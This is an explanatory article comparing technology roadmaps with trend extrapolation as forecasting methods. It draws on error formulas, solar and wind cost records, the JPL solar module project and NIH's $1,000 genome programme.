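# How technology roadmaps have fared against trend extrapolation as forecasts

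## Two ways to date a technology, and how to score them

Technology forecasting means predicting when a machine, material or technique will arrive, how well it will perform or what it will cost. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to identify militarily important technologies. Companies took it up more widely in the 1960s and 1970s. Forecasters have never settled on a best method. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) say the choice depends on the available data and experts, the field and the user's needs.

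In a roadmap forecast, also called a bottom-up forecast, the forecaster breaks the goal into the components it requires, estimates when each will be ready or what each will cost, and uses those estimates to predict the goal's date or cost. In a trend forecast, the forecaster measures how fast the technology has improved and assumes that rate will continue, without modelling how the progress will come about.

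Suppose a car maker wants to know when an electric car will cost no more than a petrol one. Its engineers could make a roadmap forecast by listing the battery chemistry, motor and assembly line the car needs and putting a date on each. An analyst could make a trend forecast by plotting past electric car prices and extending the line until it reaches the price of a petrol car. A combined forecast takes the requirement from a component analysis and the date from a trend. The engineers might work out that the electric car will match the petrol car's price once batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the analyst would then use the trend in battery prices to estimate the year that happens.

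Roadmaps began as planning tools. The usual account starts with the electronics company Motorola, which in the mid-1970s was trying to match expensive technology programmes to the products it hoped to sell. Its staff described the method in a journal in 1987. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping* (2020), found older cases in the archives, including a 1963 NASA chart of space missions. The chip industry then used roadmaps on a much larger scale, with a US workshop of ninety people in 1991 and an international roadmap that ran from 1999 to 2015. The international roadmap's compilers assumed that Moore's law would continue and asked what the industry had to develop to sustain it. Moore's law originally meant the regular doubling of transistors per chip, but forecasting researchers use the name for any exponential improvement with time.

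Kerr and Phaal also describe a distinction, drawn by a European association of industrial research managers, between working backwards from a fixed goal and working forwards from present technology. The distinction matters when people treat roadmaps as forecasts, because only a forward roadmap produces a date as its result. A backward roadmap starts with the goal and often its date.

### The inside view and the outside view

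Roadmaps draw on knowledge of the particular case, while trends draw on knowledge of how similar cases turned out. Psychologists have found that people use the second kind of evidence far too little. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished the two in *Intuitive Prediction*. They called reasoning from the parts of the problem an internal approach, and asking how long such projects usually last an external approach. These are now known as the inside view and the outside view, terms that Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) were early to use in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*.

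Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when many of their past projects have overrun. They traced it to neglect of evidence from other projects. A building is finished on time only if no delivery runs late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Adding a safety margin rarely helps enough, because people adjust too little from their first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky also observed, in a point that applies directly to roadmaps, that people estimating the cost of developing a new product tend to split the total into components, and so take the inside view. They are more likely to consider other projects when asked what percentage it will go over budget.

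In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes making the mistake himself. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about comparable teams. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke, but argues more generally that a well-chosen class of past cases puts the forecast in roughly the right region.

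A trend forecast is one kind of outside view, because it relies on past outcomes rather than a plan. But the textbook team also extrapolated, from the time its first two chapters took, and Kahneman counts that as the inside view. Those chapters were easier than the rest, and the team's commitment was probably at its peak. A short record from early in a single project is therefore a weak basis for a forecast. According to LessWrong, an online forum about forecasting and reasoning, the term "outside view" now covers more than its original sense of an estimate from similar past cases. For some questions, hardly any similar cases exist. Kahneman and Tversky's example was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia.

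### The arithmetic of a trend

If a cost falls by the same percentage every year, its logarithm falls along a straight line:

log(cost after t years) = log(cost now) − rate × t

The slope is easier to picture as a halving time, the time the cost takes to fall by half. The wait for a given cost is then

waiting time = halving time × log2(current cost / target cost)

where log2 counts the halvings: one for a target at half of today's cost, two for a quarter, and so on. For a performance measure that rises, the doubling time replaces the halving time and the ratio turns upside down.

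Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015) in *How predictable is technological progress?*. Their price had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, halving in just under seven years. At that rate, reaching $0.20 per watt would take slightly more than two halvings, or about 14 years, so a forecaster extrapolating the trend in 2013 would have predicted 2027.

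The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the target, so a wrong target shifts the date only slightly when the trend is steep. An error of a factor of ten in the target moves the date by 3.3 halving times. That is about 23 years for solar modules, but just over three years for a technology whose cost halves annually. A rough estimate of the target is therefore good enough for combined forecasts of fast-moving technologies.

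No real series runs exactly along its line. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by the average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of washing out. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and let the forecaster estimate the slope from the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error in log cost, τ years ahead, is then

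K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second, which grows faster, comes from error in the estimated slope. When the slope is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error 20 years out is about three times that at five years.

All this assumes that the underlying rate holds. The National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change substantially. Such changes may cause a lasting rise or fall in the rate. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their data, but judged them neither large nor common enough to prevent forecasting.

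An older rule puts production in the place of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of aeroplanes fell by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number ever made. As a formula, Wright's law is

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b at 0.32, the cost drops by 20% per doubling, and it takes about three doublings to halve it.

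If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law and Moore's law coincide. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that the yearly fall in log cost then equals Wright's exponent b times the yearly growth in log cumulative production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, which explains why the two laws forecast about equally well. Moore's law gives the cost in a given year, but Wright's law gives the cost at a given level of cumulative production, so getting a date from it requires forecasting production first.

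### The arithmetic of a roadmap

When a technology's components can be developed in parallel, the technology is ready when the last component, the bottleneck, is ready. Prices behave differently, since component costs add up. But each component has a range of possible finish dates, not a single known one.

If a goal needs three independent components, each with an even chance of being ready by 2035, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so 2035 is too early a median date for the goal. The goal has an even chance only once each component's chance of being ready reaches about 79%, the cube root of one half. How much later that happens depends on how uncertain the dates are. If each component's date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the even-odds date for the goal is about 2039. With ten such components, the delay is seven or eight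 years instead of four.

Independence is a strong assumption, because components that share a budget or a laboratory tend to run early or late together. If they do, the chance of having all three by 2035 lies between 12.5% and 50%.

Alternative routes to a component make an earlier date more likely. Suppose the goal needs one component, and three independent lines of research each have an even chance of supplying it by 2035. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and under the same bell curve the even-odds date becomes about 2031. For a goal with three components and three routes to each, the chance of having everything by 2035 is 0.875³, or 67%, against 12.5% with one route apiece. A forecaster who knows of only one route to each component can therefore date the goal much too late. Funders can deliberately create alternative routes by backing rival projects. Nelson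 (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation, recommended this to the US Air Force where the advance sought was large, the best approach was uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

People misjudge both structures. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which most subjects twice chose the less likely of two bets on drawing marbles from a bag. They preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (probability 0.48) to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red (0.50). They also preferred that single draw to a bet on at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (0.52). Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the probability of one stage and do not adjust far enough. The same habit would lead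 roadmap writers to date goals with many requirements too early and goals with many alternative routes too late.

Trend extrapolation avoids this error because the measured rate already includes the effects of past delays and substitutions. But it cannot predict a bottleneck that the technology has not yet reached.

### Keeping score

To compare roadmaps with trend extrapolation, we have to score their past forecasts on accuracy. The National Research Council argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate if it leads to a better decision. That standard is reasonable for a planner, but it gives no way to compare methods.

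The first step is to separate predictions from targets, which are dates or costs that a funder commits to aim for. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, from an OTexts online textbook, defines a forecast as the most accurate prediction the evidence allows and a goal as what one would like to happen. A missed target may show only that whoever set it was ambitious. Roadmaps need particular care because the same document often serves as both a prediction and a target.

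Many roadmap forecasts are also conditional, for example ten years at a certain budget. If the money never arrives, the forecast hasn't been tested, so it counts as neither a hit nor a miss. A date given without such a condition counts as a miss if the technology is late, even if a lack of funding caused the delay.

A fair test uses only data that existed on the forecast date. Researchers can test trend forecasts this way long afterwards by hindcasting. They choose a past date, fit the line to earlier data alone, and compare the result with what followed. Farmer and Lafond used this method, as did Nagy and colleagues. Hindsight can still slip in. When Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law, they used the true figures for later production, which no forecaster would have had.

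A forecast's error is measured in years if it named a date, and as the ratio of predicted to actual cost if it named a cost. Nagy and colleagues score the logarithm of that ratio, so a forecast of double the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half. The halving time, which is how long a technology's cost takes to fall by half, converts one measure into the other. At the average rates in Farmer and Lafond's data, a twofold cost error corresponds to about seven years for solar modules but only ten months for DNA sequencing.

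A forecast is unresolved if its date is still ahead and the milestone has not happened. Once the date passes without the milestone, the forecast is too early by at least the years that have passed since, though the final error is unknown.

These rules do not remove selection bias. Well-known cases are not a random sample, since people remember the technologies that improved quickly and the projects that notoriously stalled. Larger collections have a milder form of the same problem. Farmer and Lafond gathered the cost series they could find, 66 after removing near-duplicates, and then dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. They made that cut after seeing the full series, so their results describe trends in technologies that turned out to improve.

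A funded roadmap can also help bring about the result it predicts. Kerr and Phaal recount that Robert Galvin, who ran Motorola when it developed its roadmaps, praised them partly because they "attract resources from business and government". If a roadmap attracts funding and its goal is then met on time, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the success was foresight. Trend forecasts have the same problem, since the chip industry planned its research around Moore's law for more than two decades.

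## Energy technology costs: cost curves against experts and engineering plans

Energy is a good field for comparing forecasting methods, because governments have paid for cost forecasts since the 1970s and the later costs are on record. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They compared expert elicitations, which are structured surveys in which specialists give a range of likely costs for a future year, with four statistical models that forecast cost from either time (Moore's law) or cumulative production (Wright's law). Each forecast ran from a past year to 2019, a span of at most ten years, and the researchers checked it against the observed 2019 cost.

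They could do this for six technologies. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, lists them in *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports that the models' medians were nearer the observed cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. Each forecast ran from a 5th to a 95th percentile, so a well-calibrated forecaster's range should contain the true cost nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. Width is part of the reason, since the experts' ranges were generally narrower when Meng and colleagues went on to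 forecast costs for 2030.

The models won five of the six comparisons, but six is a small sample. If the two methods were equally good and the results independent, the models would still win at least five about 11% of the time. The results are not independent, though, because the same climate policies lowered the costs of both solar and wind. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

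For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and historical data were higher than the actual cost in 2019, so both methods underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces.

Surveys of wind specialists show how large the experts' error could be. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compared a 2020 survey with one from 2015 and found that experts had halved the costs they expected for 2050. Yet their stated uncertainty stayed modest. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* gives the later survey's low-cost case, and experts saw only a 10% chance that costs would fall below it. Their central estimate for 2050 was about 1.4 times that low-cost case, a smaller gap than the twofold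 revision they had just made.

Experts are sometimes too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) found that forecasters overestimated cost reductions in nuclear power and underestimated them in offshore wind. Because nuclear costs were rising over much of this period, extrapolating from the past would have produced higher cost forecasts for nuclear power than the experts made. It would also have produced lower ones for offshore wind.

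This evidence does not test roadmaps, because an expert answering a survey may reason from components, past prices or a general impression, and the survey records only the answer. Gambhir and colleagues treat engineering assessment, which builds up a cost from materials, equipment and labour, as a separate method from expert elicitation. Testing that method requires a case in which engineers listed the parts, priced them and set a date.

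### The American plan for cheap solar modules

The US government paid for such a plan in 1975. Maycock, of the firm Photovoltaic Energy Systems, traces it to an October 1973 conference at Cherry Hill, where Gene Ralph presented a detailed plan, with milestones, for developing solar cells. In January 1975 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA research centre in California, began what became the Flat-Plate Solar Array Project. The goal was to develop solar modules that converted 10% of sunlight into electricity, lasted 20 years and sold for $0.50 per peak watt (the capacity to generate one watt in full sunlight) in 1975 dollars. According to JPL's *Flat-plate solar array project*, the technology was to be ready by 1985, and the price goal was equivalent to $1.07 in 1985 dollars. Costs had to fall about a hundredfold, according to JPL's *Flat-Plate Solar Array Project* (1986).

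JPL split the work among groups, each with a cost goal for its own part. One worked on purifying silicon and another on turning it into thin sheets. Others dealt with the cells, the manufacturing process and the encapsulation that protects the finished module from the weather. JPL assessed an encapsulation system costing $0.25 per square foot. A square foot of a 10% efficient module produces about nine watts in full sun, so encapsulation could take up less than three of the fifty cents per watt.

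In a cost study from the late 1970s, JPL calculated that a large factory running at full capacity could sell solar modules for 39.9 cents per watt, with a higher price in less favourable conditions. This roadmap forecast was conditional on a factory of that size being built and run at full capacity.

JPL's *Silicon Sheet* (1986) reports large savings in the cost of silicon sheet, but the sheet task did not make the advances needed to meet its cost goals. Expensive sheet raises the price of the whole module even if every other group meets its goals. The project closed in September 1986.

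The 1985 goal of fifty cents per watt in 1975 money is very roughly $2 in 2013 money. Farmer and Lafond put the price of solar modules at $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the goal had been met by then. Extending their average decline of about 10% a year back from 2013 gives a price of $2 in about 2004. But the price strayed well off its trend line in the early 2000s, so it may have reached $2 several years later. The goal was therefore met somewhere between 2004 and 2013, about 20 to 30 years late.

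A forecaster could have seen the difficulty in 1975 by extrapolating past prices. A hundredfold fall is 6.6 halvings, so achieving it in ten years would require the price to halve every 18 months. That is about the pace of transistors and memory chips in Farmer and Lafond's data. Solar cell prices had been falling far more slowly. Solar cells cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. If the 1975 price was a hundred times the goal, or around $200 per watt in 2013 money, it had halved about every six years. At that rate, the price would reach the goal in about 2014.

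The projected date depends heavily on the starting price. Maycock quotes Joe Lindmayer, founder of the solar company Solarex, telling the Cherry Hill conference that a panel could already be made for $20 per watt. That is less than half the price implied by a hundredfold gap, and a line drawn through it from 1956 reaches the goal in the mid-1990s. Two-point lines are crude, and the 1956 price predates the first practical use of solar cells, on a satellite in 1958. Even so, both projected dates are more accurate than 1985. The mid-1990s date is about 9 to 18 years too early, and the date based on the higher starting price is 1 to 10 years too late.

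Wright's law would have raised the same doubt. The usual estimate at the time was that cost fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. The federal programme hoped for 500 megawatts of production a year by 1986. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the industry had made less than a megawatt before their solar series begins, so reaching a total of a gigawatt would have taken ten doublings or slightly more. Ten doublings would have cut the cost about ninefold. A hundredfold cut would have taken 21, multiplying cumulative production by more than a million.

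The 1985 date was a target, and JPL's engineers may not have expected to meet it. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) observe in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that the physical nature of solar panels has hardly changed. The engineers' component analysis was right that modules of roughly this kind could become that cheap, but the plan allowed too little time.

Component models have also helped to explain the fall in solar costs after the fact. Gregory Nemet's *Beyond the learning curve* (2006) split the cost of modules into factors such as factory size, efficiency and the price of silicon, and found that these three contributed most to the fall. Accumulated production experience, the usual explanation for Wright's law, only weakly accounted for changes in them. This breakdown is useful to a government deciding what to fund, but it gives a forecaster several unknowns in place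 of one. Someone in 1980 would have had to predict the size of factories and the price of silicon twenty years ahead.

### How far off a trend usually is

Solar power is a famous success for trend forecasting, which makes it a poor guide to how trends do in general. Farmer and Lafond offer a better one. They applied the same simple method to 53 technologies and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from the previous five yearly changes in cost. The last section gave their error formula without one factor. In full, the expected squared error is

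K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The added fraction is needed because the forecaster must estimate K, the size of the yearly shocks, from the same few data points. It matters only when m, the number of past yearly changes used, is small.

Suppose a forecaster has five yearly changes (m = 5), looks ten years ahead (τ = 10) and measures a yearly noise of 0.15 (K), the figure for solar modules. The fraction is 4/2, or 2, and the bracket is 10 + 100/5, or 30. Their product times 0.15² is 1.35, whose square root is 1.16. This is an error in the natural logarithm of cost, so the typical error is a factor of e^1.16, or about 3.2. If the forecast is $1, an error of that size means an actual price of about 30 cents or $3.

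Real errors are larger still, because a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added this autocorrelation to their model and found that a value of 0.63, on a scale where zero means shocks in successive years are unrelated, matched the errors they had observed. Without autocorrelation, the model underestimated squared errors by about half. In the example above, adding it raises the typical error from a factor of 3.2 to about 4.5, although their formula is only approximate with so few data points.

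Forecasts are much more accurate with a longer record. With the 33 yearly changes available for solar modules in 2013, the same calculation gives a typical ten-year error of about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept shrinking as they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test widely. This is evidence that rates of progress are fairly stable, because if they changed often, forecasts based only on recent data would be more accurate.

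We can now score their solar forecast. Extending their 10% annual decline from $0.82 per watt in 2013 gives about $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 module cost at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 1.3, which is equivalent to two or three years of progress and well within the expected error. The forecasts that Meng and colleagues checked were also too high.

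Trend forecasts do not generally underestimate progress. Across all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trends implied, though they had fewer technologies to test. The underestimates in energy seem specific to solar, wind and electrolysers in the 2010s, when governments were buying them in quantity.

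A factor of 3.2 is nearly 12 years of progress at 10% a year, which is longer than the ten-year forecast itself. With the longer record, the equivalent is about seven years. Farmer and Lafond found that yearly noise rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so on average a ten-year forecast is off by a similar number of years whether the technology is fast or slow. Forecasts for some technologies are off by fewer years. Transistor prices, for example, fell five times as fast as solar module prices, with less than twice the noise.

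### Does counting production help?

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies. Wright's law forecast only slightly better, even though it uses more information and the test used actual later production. Its advantage was mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. For solar modules, the unexplained yearly noise was 0.145 with Wright's law and 0.153 with Moore's.

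The two laws coincide when cumulative production grows steadily, which it usually does because a running total smooths out fluctuations in annual output. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. If output grows by 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as that of output.

Lafond and colleagues report that earlier work by Alberth (2008) had instead found Wright's law vastly superior when forecasting over a number of production doublings rather than years. They also cite research on technologies that kept getting cheaper at a steady rate although little production experience had built up. Whether production causes costs to fall is a separate question from which law forecasts better. Baumgärtner and Farmer point to evidence from the Second World War, when governments ordered huge quantities of equipment for reasons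 unrelated to price. The extra demand did lower costs, yet a plain exponential trend predicted them about as well as Wright's law.

Moore's law and Wright's law will give different cost forecasts once deployment growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind, at their current growth rates, would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity in 2050 will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment figures.

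### Trends in the components

A single trend line for total cost can hide parts whose costs change at different rates. Using about 20,000 data points from around 65 countries, Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building solar and wind plants into the main equipment (the solar module or wind turbine) and everything else, including cables, installation and permits. For solar, both costs have fallen by about 12% a year. For wind, turbine costs have fallen by 4% a year, while the remaining costs have not fallen.

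This matters because a total cost keeps falling only as long as its largest parts do. Suppose a wind farm costs $100, half for the turbine and half for everything else, and only the turbine gets cheaper. The total falls by 2% a year at first, and a forecaster who extended that rate for 35 years would expect a cost of about $50. Over those 35 years the price of the turbine halves twice, to $12.50, but the rest still costs $50. The actual total is $62.50, and it can't fall below $50 however cheap the turbine becomes.

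On this basis Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35, while solar continues to fall. They suggest that the two differ because wind turbines became cheaper partly by becoming larger, and larger turbines are harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so installers could standardise their work.

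In this case, analyzing the components separately improves the trend forecast, at least in principle. The forecaster needs to know only that turbine costs and installation costs have different records, not how engineers will make a cheaper turbine. The forecasts for 2050 cannot be checked yet. When the researchers withheld recent data and forecast it from the rest, the results agreed with what had happened. However, the researchers acknowledge that two short global series are too little to test the global trends meaningfully.

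The choice of components is also a judgement. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that forecasts for electrolysers can differ materially even when everyone assumes the same learning rate. One analyst may pool all types of electrolyser in every country, so that each new plant makes all later ones cheaper. Another may count each type or region separately, so that each has less production behind it and its costs fall more slowly. Both approaches are defensible, though splitting a technology into many parts leaves less data on each and makes estimates of their trends noisier.

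For technologies too new to have a cost record, forecasters can borrow learning rates from elsewhere. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), for example, experts rated the complexity of each component, and the researchers converted those ratings into learning rates. The experts assessed equipment designs they could see rather than predicting prices decades ahead. When the researchers checked the method, its cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

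Climate researchers use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* notes that most of these models have underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models and found that 85% of the scenarios put solar costs above the median of their forecasts. Correcting the scenarios' outdated starting costs removed most of the gap. Some scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has.

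### Records beyond energy

Broader reviews of old forecasts reach similar conclusions, though they compare looser categories than roadmap and trend. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy of technology forecasts*, looked at nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only method and time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. However, the events experts predicted were more likely to happen eventually, so experts seemed better at judging whether something would arrive than when.

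In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Richard Albright (2002) reported that a panel judged about 80% of their computing and communications forecasts correct, against fewer than half in other fields. He thought the likely reason was that computing had long, steady trends in cost and performance. This comparison is not enough to tell whether the forecasting method or the subject accounts for the accuracy, because computing continued to improve exponentially for decades after the forecasts.

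The main danger to any trend forecast is a sudden jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, searched nearly forty historical trends for such jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events advanced at least one trend by more than a century, among them the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. The group chose some of the trends because people had suggested they contained jumps, so jumps are probably less common in ordinary trends.

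## Genome sequencing: the $1,000 genome

DNA sequencing made a jump of this kind when the cost per human genome fell about a hundredfold in the two years after October 2007. More than three years before the fall began, a US funding agency had published an analysis of the components such a fall would need and how long it might take. The agency also tracked the cost from 2001 to 2022, so we can compare its roadmap forecast with one that someone could have made at the time by extrapolating the trend.

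A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The human genome is about three billion bases (DNA's four chemical letters) long. Sequencing machines read DNA only in short stretches, so a laboratory breaks it into fragments, prepares them chemically and reads each one. Software then joins overlapping reads into a new genome (de novo sequencing) or lines them up against an existing one (re-sequencing, which is easier). The laboratory has to read every stretch several times to catch errors and fill gaps. The average number of readings is called the coverage. Most of the money goes on chemicals, machines, staff and computing.

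### The Human Genome Project's plan

Early cost estimates for the first human genome rose quickly. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, trace the first estimate to a Californian proposal of 1984–85, with an expected cost of about $100 million over ten to twenty years. In 1988 the National Research Council proposed spending $200 million a year for fifteen years. The council estimated the total at $3 billion to $6 billion, or $1 to $2 per base, and the project won approval at $3 billion.

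The Human Genome Project's first five-year plan began with the 1991 fiscal year, so its planned fifteen years would have ended in 2005. The project finished in 2003, two years early. According to the trade magazine GEN, it met goals that many people had thought unreachable.

The evidence that the Human Genome Project came in under budget is weaker than the evidence that it finished early. The usual figure for its total cost is $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, slightly below the approved budget. But Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand warn in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* that the total depends on what one includes. The project also paid for sequencing a bacterium, yeast, a worm and a fruit fly, and contributions from outside the United States are difficult to estimate.

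Dividing $2.7 billion by three billion bases gives 90 cents per base, just below the planned range. That average includes the cost of years of mapping and method development. By September 2001, US centres could produce a draft-quality genome for $95.3 million, or about three cents per base, excluding the manual work needed to finish a sequence. The planners had greatly overestimated how much it would cost to sequence an additional base by the end of the project.

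The project relied on improving existing methods and did not depend on an invention. Schloss recalls in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that, before sequencing expanded, the dedicated funding calls concentrated on automating and miniaturising those methods. The agency also funded more radical ideas, but most of them matured after the project ended. With a known method to improve and a steady budget, the planners had close to ideal conditions for a roadmap forecast.

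### The 2004 funding calls

The next goal, a $1,000 genome, did require new technology. Jacob (2014), in *The $1,000 Genome Is Here*, dates this goal to a December 2001 retreat at the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). In February 2004 its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), published two calls for grant applications. Sequencing a mammalian genome then cost between $10 million and $50 million.

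NIH's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004) aimed to cut the cost of sequencing a genome a hundredfold, to $100,000. NIH wrote that with further investment it "may be possible to achieve proof of principle or even early stage commercialization" within five years. *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004), also from NIH, aimed for a ten-thousandfold reduction, to about $1,000, which NIH considered "likely to require as much as ten years". It also states the nearer goal more firmly, as a hundredfold reduction in about five years.

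The dollar figures were targets. NIH called each a "useful target cost" and justified it by the research it would make affordable, without adding up the prices of components. The dates were closer to predictions, because NIH described the ten years as an estimate and considered what would follow if it was correct. The dates depended on funding, which arrived, so they can be compared with what happened.

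NIH based the dates on an assessment of the available methods. The standard machines separated DNA fragments by size in fine glass tubes called capillaries. Most specialists expected the cost of sequencing with these machines to halve a few more times, to a floor of perhaps $5 million per genome. Moving the same process onto a chip might halve the cost several more times.

NIH's leading candidate for the hundredfold reduction was sequencing by extension, in which an enzyme copies the DNA one base at a time and a detector records each addition. Developers still had to make labelled bases that an enzyme would accept and find enzymes that used them accurately. They also had to distinguish the signal from the background, count consecutive identical bases correctly, and keep many copies of a fragment adding the same base at the same time. Even then, the method produced reads of at most 100 bases,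 compared with about 1,000 from capillary machines, and short reads are hard to assemble.

The most familiar candidate for cutting sequencing costs ten-thousandfold was the nanopore, a tiny hole that would identify bases as a DNA strand passed through it. NIH added that this was almost certainly not the only way to achieve the reduction.

NHGRI spread its grants across these methods, which was the policy of parallel routes that Nelson had recommended to the Air Force. GEN (2005) names 454 Life Sciences, Agencourt Bioscience, LI-COR, Microchip Biotechnologies and Stephen Quake of Stanford among the first recipients for the $100,000 goal. NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster* lists a later grant of $2.2 million to a team in California to separate DNA fragments along the tip of a microscope probe. Schloss, who directed the programme, counts 67 lead investigators between 2004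 and 2013, just over half of them new to NIH research funding.

The $100,000 forecast was very good. In NHGRI's data, the cost of sequencing a genome was $108,065 in July 2009 and $70,333 in October, so it fell below $100,000 five to eight months after the five-year deadline. In 2010, NHGRI announced that the programme had surpassed the goal in 2009.

Whether the $1,000 genome arrived on time depends on whose cost figure one uses. In January 2014 Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, announced a system that it said could sequence a genome for $1,000. MIT Technology Review's *Does Illumina Have the First $1,000 Genome?* (2014) covered the announcement, and Jacob considered the goal met. By that measure, NIH's ten-year timeline was right to within a month. But the institute's cost series stood at $4,008 that January and first fell below $1,000 in February 2019, five years late.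 It had reached $1,015 in February 2017, so the strict threshold exaggerates the delay. By January 2014 the cost had already gone through 13 of the 15 halvings needed to reach $1,000 from its level ten years earlier.

Both successes are for the easier version of NIH's goal. NIH wanted de novo sequences at least as good as the 2002 draft of the mouse genome, with re-sequencing as a nearer goal. Since January 2008, NHGRI's series has tracked the cost of re-sequencing. The figures also leave out quality control, assembly and interpretation of the results.

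### What the trend predicted

Between September 2001 and July 2004, the cost of sequencing a genome fell from $95.3 million to $19.9 million. That is 2.26 halvings in 34 months, or one every 15 months. Reaching $100,000 would take another 7.6 halvings, and reaching $1,000 would take 14.3. At that rate, the cost would reach $100,000 in early 2014 and $1,000 in mid-2022.

A forecaster in February 2004 would not have had the last few months of that data, and the result is sensitive to where the record stops. NIH's calls also give a longer trend, with the cost per base falling from tens of dollars in the 1980s to a few cents in 2004. That is roughly a thousandfold fall over two decades, or a halving about every two years. The table compares the resulting dates.

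| Forecast | $100,000 genome | $1,000 genome |
|---|---|---|
| NIH calls, February 2004 | about 2009 | about 2014 |
| Trend, 1980s to 2004 | about 2017 | about 2030 |
| Trend, September 2001 to October 2003 | early 2018 | mid-2029 |
| Trend, September 2001 to January 2004 | early 2015 | early 2024 |
| Trend, September 2001 to July 2004 | early 2014 | mid-2022 |
| Trend, September 2001 to October 2007 | late 2017 | mid-2028 |
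| Recorded cost | July to October 2009 | February 2019 |

The roadmap was clearly more accurate than the trend lines on the $100,000 genome. It was about half a year too early, while the trend lines were between four and nine years too late. On the $1,000 genome, the roadmap was five years too early and the trend lines were three to twelve years too late. The line ending in July 2004 was closer than the roadmap by nearly two years, the line ending in January 2004 was about as close, and the others were further off. If $1,015 counts as a $1,000 genome, the roadmap's error shrinks to three years and it is more accurate than all the trend lines.

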